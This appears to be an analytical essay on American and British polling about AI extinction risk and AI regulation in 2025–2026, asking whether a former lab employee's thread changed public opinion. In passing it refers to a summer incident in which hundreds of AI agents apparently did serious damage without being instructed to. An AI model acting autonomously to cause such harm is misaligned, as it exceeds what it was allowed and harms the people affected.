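In October 2025, eleven months before Coxon's thread, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. In the poll, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% said it was somewhat or very likely to become so advanced that humans could no longer control it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), which reports these figures, adds that 85% of the chatbot users in the survey found chatbots at least somewhat helpful.

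Most Americans were willing to tell a pollster that AI might destroy humanity almost a year before Coxon wrote that people at the labs believed it too, so his thread can't have introduced the public to the idea. It could still have made people more afraid, or more willing to mention an existing fear outside a poll.

"Somewhat likely" is also a weak answer. In 2023 YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 44% of people thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons and 25% for an alien invasion. If a quarter of people will give that answer about aliens, a fair number of the 53% who gave it about AI probably weren't very worried.

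### The same question since 2023

Polls that repeat the same question over time are much better evidence of change than single polls, but most surveys of attitudes to AI capture only one moment, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*

The most useful series of polls repeats a question about how concerned people are, "if at all", that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults in April 2023, and a smaller YouGov (2023) survey asked 1,989 that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the answers of 1,110 adults in late 2024. YouGov asked again in June 2025, and YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens in spring 2026.

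| Interviews | Very or somewhat concerned | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | YouGov |
| November 2023 | 43% | YouGov |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| June 2025 | 43% | YouGov |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 45% | YouGov |

The share of Americans worried about extinction fell from 46% to 36%, then rose to 45% in spring 2026, before the Hugging Face incident. The last poll had a margin of error of 3.8 points, which makes the margin about 5.4 points for the difference between two polls of that size. The rise from 36% to 45% is therefore probably real, but the one-point difference between the first and last polls is too small to show a change. Americans were about as worried in spring 2026 as they had been three years earlier.

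In April 2023, GPT-4 was about three weeks old and AI was all over the news. Twenty months later, the models were considerably better but fewer people were worried, which suggests that this kind of fear can fade even when the technology keeps improving.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports later results by political leaning. The share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The rise among liberals is the largest change in any of the extinction polls.

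YouGov may have finished the interviews for this poll before Coxon posted, so the thread may not explain the results. The poll's article number falls between those of an article on a poll of 28–31 August and one on how Britons felt after that week's warnings about AI.

Other surveys suggest that Democrats and Republicans had begun to differ earlier. In data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a group that runs psychological studies, found that political alignment had no significant effect on concern about AI. In early 2026, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race.

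That last survey also shows how much wording can matter. Overall, 41% of people were concerned that some technology would end the human race, slightly fewer than the 45% who said so about AI a little later. AI is a technology, so the first figure should be at least as high as the second. The gap is small enough to be chance, but anyone comparing differently worded polls should expect errors of about this size, often larger.

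### What the September polls found

The poll that drew the most headlines came from Public First, which interviewed 2,064 American adults for POLITICO on 13–15 September. In it, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity: 17% called this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

SmarterArticles puts fear at 53% the previous October and concludes that the week of the thread "did move the numbers". The comparison doesn't work because the two polls offered different answers, and nothing in the polls shows how those answers correspond. If "moderate risk" means roughly the same as "somewhat likely", fear rose by ten points. If only the "significant" and "almost certain" answers count, fear fell by sixteen points, to 37%.

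News outlets exaggerated the result further. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) kept the word "risk", but Common Dreams changed it to "fear" in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and Landymore (2026) changed it to "terrified" in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. People can think a risk is moderate without being terrified of it. When YouGov asked people in spring 2026 to tick any feelings they had about AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 23% chose "scared".

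Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That is 28 points above YouGov's spring figure.

Part of this gap comes from how the two pollsters handle people with no opinion. In YouGov's poll, 18% were "not sure", compared with only about 2% in Quinnipiac's. Excluding them raises YouGov's figure to 54% and Quinnipiac's to 74%, which narrows the gap to 20 points. Quinnipiac's wording is also milder, since it is much easier to worry about something that "could potentially threaten" survival than something that "will cause" extinction. The samples differ too, because Quinnipiac telephones random numbers, while YouGov polls people who signed up to take surveys online. Some of the remaining 20 points may be a real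 increase, but there is no good way to tell how many.

Quinnipiac repeated one question from before the thread, whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53%. If the earlier rise of a point a month had continued, it would have been around 61%.

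This is the cleanest comparison available, and it shows no effect from the summer's hacks or the thread. But it doesn't measure views on extinction, and someone could become frightened of what AI will do by 2030 while still expecting it to help with their emails next week.

Other polls from those weeks do suggest that opinion moved. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers interviews for The Economist on 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports a rise in concern in Britain too. The British result makes it harder to attribute the whole change to American party politics, but it doesn't help separate the effect of the hacks from that of the thread, because Britons had read about both.

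In a widely reported Pew Research Center survey published on 16 September, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives the interview dates as 22–28 June, before anyone outside the companies knew about the Hugging Face incident, so the survey could not show a change in opinion in September. Pew had already used these findings in August, when *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reported that concern was growing among the young.

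### Support for a pause or for regulation

Well before Coxon's thread, most Americans wanted AI development to slow down, as he and his supporters did. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that preference more than a year earlier. Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, sponsored a survey of 2,000 adults that found strong support for an immediate pause. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* covers an Economist/YouGov poll from May 2026, and Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* has figures from August. After the thread, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) carried a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre.

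| When | Pollster or report | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Axios Harris | Should companies build AI slowly and get it right, or quickly despite mistakes? | 77% slowly |
| September–October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Do you support an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe? | Just under two-thirds yes |
| Spring 2026 | YouGov | Should AI be more or less regulated? | 75% more, 4% less |
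| May 2026 | Economist/YouGov, in Tech Newsday | How fast is AI advancing? | 71% too fast |
| August 2026 | Rutgers University | Strict regulation, or minimal regulation to promote innovation? | 59% strict, 25% minimal |
| 13–15 September 2026 | POLITICO, in SmarterArticles | Is AI "good enough" to pause, or should development carry on? | 48% pause, 31% carry on |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Which of four paces should companies adopt? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
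| Reported 8 October 2026 | AP-NORC, in Scripps News | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast |

Differences in wording explain most of the apparent fall in support in the rows about a pause, from nearly two-thirds to 48% and then 30%. Quinnipiac's option to stop is close to what the Future of Life Institute proposed, but it got less than half the support because people could also choose to slow down. In total, 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop or slow down, which happens to match the Axios Harris figure from May 2025.

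*Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll published on 18 September, found the same preference for slowing down over stopping, and found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The public seems to have shared Coxon's fear without accepting the temporary ban he had raised.

The polls show no sign that the thread created new demand for regulation. If anything, a slightly smaller share of people said AI was moving too fast in October than in May, though the two polls came from different pollsters. Demand was already so high before the thread that it had little room to grow. In September, 86% of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

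### Whether people cared enough to act

People can hold an opinion for years without it affecting how they vote or what they talk about. Worry about extinction from AI was common in spring 2026, but YouGov found that only 18% were very concerned about it. More people were very concerned about each of the 15 other possible harms in the poll, from misleading deepfakes (63%) to the reinforcement of social biases (37%).

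Quinnipiac found 38% very concerned in September. The "very concerned" share more than doubled between the two polls, while total concern rose by about 60%, but differences between the polls make the comparison unreliable. This is weak evidence that people who were already worried became more worried during the autumn.

SmarterArticles argues that the belief had almost no effect on behaviour. Its best example is a march of about 300 people past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The campaign group PauseAI described the march as the largest protest ever organised specifically around AI safety. The article also notes that AI was not among the 16 national problems in Gallup's March 2026 survey of Americans' worries.

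Both examples predate the thread by about six months, so they can't show that people failed to respond to it. The Gallup example is also weak because people can't choose a worry that Gallup left off its list, so the omission shows what Gallup considered important. Both examples are still useful as a baseline, because they are consistent with a public that was worried about AI and did very little about it.

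In a conversation published by The Argument in mid-2026, Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make AI matter more to voters, and worried that the answer was "a crisis". Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's polling, compared the issue to abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, polls showed that doing so would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022. On this view, polls can measure opinion quite accurately and still fail to predict how people will act once the danger feels real.

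It is harder to tell how long the attention lasted. The thread gained few new views after its first five days. Public hostility to AI lasted longer. Roser reports that an Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post on 9–13 October found that 17% considered AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good". But dislike of AI was already widespread before September, so finding it in October doesn't show that people were still thinking about the thread.

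Weekly counts of news stories and internet searches would be better measures, as would an open-ended poll question about the country's most important problem, repeated through October and November. Even these would be hard to interpret, because by then the news included OpenAI shelving a model and Trump's AI task force, either of which could keep people searching for AI for reasons unrelated to Coxon.

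### Had the public been hiding its fear?

A preference cascade among the public requires a fear that was already common and that people hid because admitting it would harm them in some way. The polls support the first condition. Fear of extinction was common in 2023 and again by June 2025, long before politicians began to repeat it.

The second half is much weaker. People told pollsters what they thought, although an anonymous web survey is rather like the secret ballot in Kuran's theory, and someone might tell YouGov what they would never tell a colleague. Telephone polls are a slightly better test because respondents speak to a person. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and a majority expected it to do them more harm than good, so people weren't embarrassed to criticise AI to a stranger. They may have been more embarrassed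 to mention extinction, and Quinnipiac didn't measure concern about human survival until after the thread, when that concern had become respectable.

Another, simpler reason for the earlier silence is that most people don't discuss things that worry them only mildly. A person who thinks extinction is "somewhat likely" but goes months without thinking about it isn't hiding anything. When the subject came up everywhere in September, such people would have started talking about it even if doing so was no less risky than before, and from the outside this looks exactly like a preference cascade.

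A list experiment, the method described earlier for finding hidden opinions, could separate the two, but all these polls asked people directly, so they could have missed concealed views on either side. By mid-September, Republicans may have had a new reason to hide their worry, because Trump had called the danger a hoax four days before The Economist's interviews began. Some of the 71% of Republicans who didn't call the risks very serious may have been more worried than they admitted.

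### Did people follow the insiders?

In an information cascade, people set aside their own judgment because others seem to know better. The natural people to follow in September were those who build AI, but Quinnipiac found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the POLITICO poll, only about half thought the leaders giving warnings believed their own warnings.

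It would be odd for people to defer to someone they neither trust nor think sincere. Coxon may have been an exception, because people may have trusted someone who had just left the industry more than they trusted his former bosses. None of these polls measured trust in Coxon.

Earlier surveys also suggest that people weren't concerned mainly because they deferred to others. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall. In 2023, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 37% of people who never used them. If less informed people were copying informed ones, the gaps should have been smaller. These figures don't prove that knowledge causes fear, because people who are afraid of AI may well read more about it.

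The partisan split fits a different kind of deference, in which people follow their own side's politicians. Sanders was proposing to ban superintelligence while Trump dismissed the danger, so liberals could have become more worried while conservatives stayed where they were. The timing is again a problem, because the parties had started to diverge before either man took his autumn position. Rutgers University found that in late 2024 more Democrats than Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, by 56% to 45%. Democrats' views had changed a great deal by September 2026, and one week of posts on X can't explain all of that change.

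### Was it the coverage or the summer's events?

In an availability cascade, fear should rise and fall with news coverage. YouGov reported rising concern in both America and Britain in September, when coverage was heaviest. Concern might later fall, as it did in the extinction series between 2023 and 2024. Lichtenberg adds that a cascade can produce "the appearance of far more agreement than may actually exist". That warning applies better to how strongly people felt than to what they believed, since a majority had called extinction at least somewhat likely a year earlier.

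Nobody can confirm the account until a pollster repeats the extinction question after the coverage has died down. If YouGov asks it again in 2027 and gets something near 45%, the news coverage probably caused the autumn's rise. A figure above 60% would be hard to explain that way.

If people were simply responding to the summer's events, concern about AI should have risen earlier, in July and August. A Rutgers University survey from August 2026, one of the few from that time, found that half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI and 30% as angry. Only 19% had been angry in late 2024, but over nearly two years, anger about jobs or electricity bills could account for the increase. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) is a more promising baseline because it asked about 1,300 adults the same core questions in February and March and again in June and July. A third wave would show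 whether opinion moved after the hacks became public.

One result in Quinnipiac's September poll fits poorly with this explanation. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing it. Yet people were supposed to have learned over the summer that agents can do serious damage without anyone telling them to. A third of the public is still a lot for a danger that would have sounded like science fiction a few years earlier, but without an earlier poll for comparison, we can't tell whether the share had grown.

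This explanation also doesn't easily account for conservatives, who had access to the same reports about the 700 agents but were no more concerned about extinction than in 2023. They may have trusted those reports less, or liberals may have had other reasons to turn against AI companies. Joshua Gans, the economist who changed his mind after reading the investigators' analysis, seems to have responded to it more directly than most people did.

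Concern about AI had already been rising gradually. Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research, has polled with Zogby Analytics since 2020 on whether AI has tremendous potential or presents significant risks such as job losses. The share choosing the risks rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026. In interviews that Roser dates to May, Gallup found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs, up from 73% in 2025. A September poll would therefore show more concern about AI than one from a few years earlier even if Coxon had never posted.

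Nobody can observe what public opinion would have been if Coxon hadn't posted his thread. Other events in the surrounding weeks could also have affected opinion, including OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, the Rogan interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, Amodei's essay and Trump's "hoax" remark, which came in the middle of POLITICO's interviews. Comparing people who had heard of Coxon with people who hadn't wouldn't isolate the thread's effect, because those who follow AI news were probably more worried to begin with.

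Roser also points out that polls of volunteers can go badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but Pew found 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel. The YouGov series also relies on volunteers. If the same sort of people give careless answers every year, the trend may still be right even though the level is wrong. The series is therefore better evidence that concern fell and recovered than that 45% is the right number.

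### Politicians and lab staff

Polls had shown large majorities in favour of slower AI development for at least sixteen months before the thread, so members of Congress who called for it risked little with voters. If members were worried and kept quiet, something other than voters must have held them back, such as donors, party leaders or the fear of sounding ridiculous.

RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a January Fox News poll in which 59% of voters thought AI was moving too quickly and only 36% were confident that the federal government could regulate it properly. A politician who read that could have concluded that voters wanted action but didn't expect any, and so seen little incentive to take up the issue. The thread changed that by making silence noticeable. Some members probably did reveal an old worry in September,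 while others joined a popular cause, and their statements look the same in either case. Their actions after the subject stops bringing them attention would be better evidence, because a member who had really been afraid for years should keep working on it.

The preference cascade explanation fits lab staff best, because there is evidence of both private fear and reluctance to show it. The 2022 survey of machine learning researchers found some of that fear, but it covered the wider field rather than the labs specifically. Nearly a quarter of the people who signed the July letter on its first day withheld their names. By late September, a few lab employees were publicly supporting a ban on superintelligence.

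Coxon told the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg on 12 September that colleagues were quietly making contingency plans and that some had looked at rural property, according to SmarterArticles. If this is accurate, it's better evidence of private fear than any post on X, because people don't usually make private plans like these to promote their employer's share sale. But it is hearsay from a man with a case to make, and looking at property takes less commitment than buying it.

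Some lab staff were already speaking out before September, as Evan Hubinger's earlier posts show. Another letter like July's would be a simple test of whether speaking out has become easier. If the preference cascade was real, noticeably fewer than a quarter of the lab employees who sign it should ask to remain anonymous.
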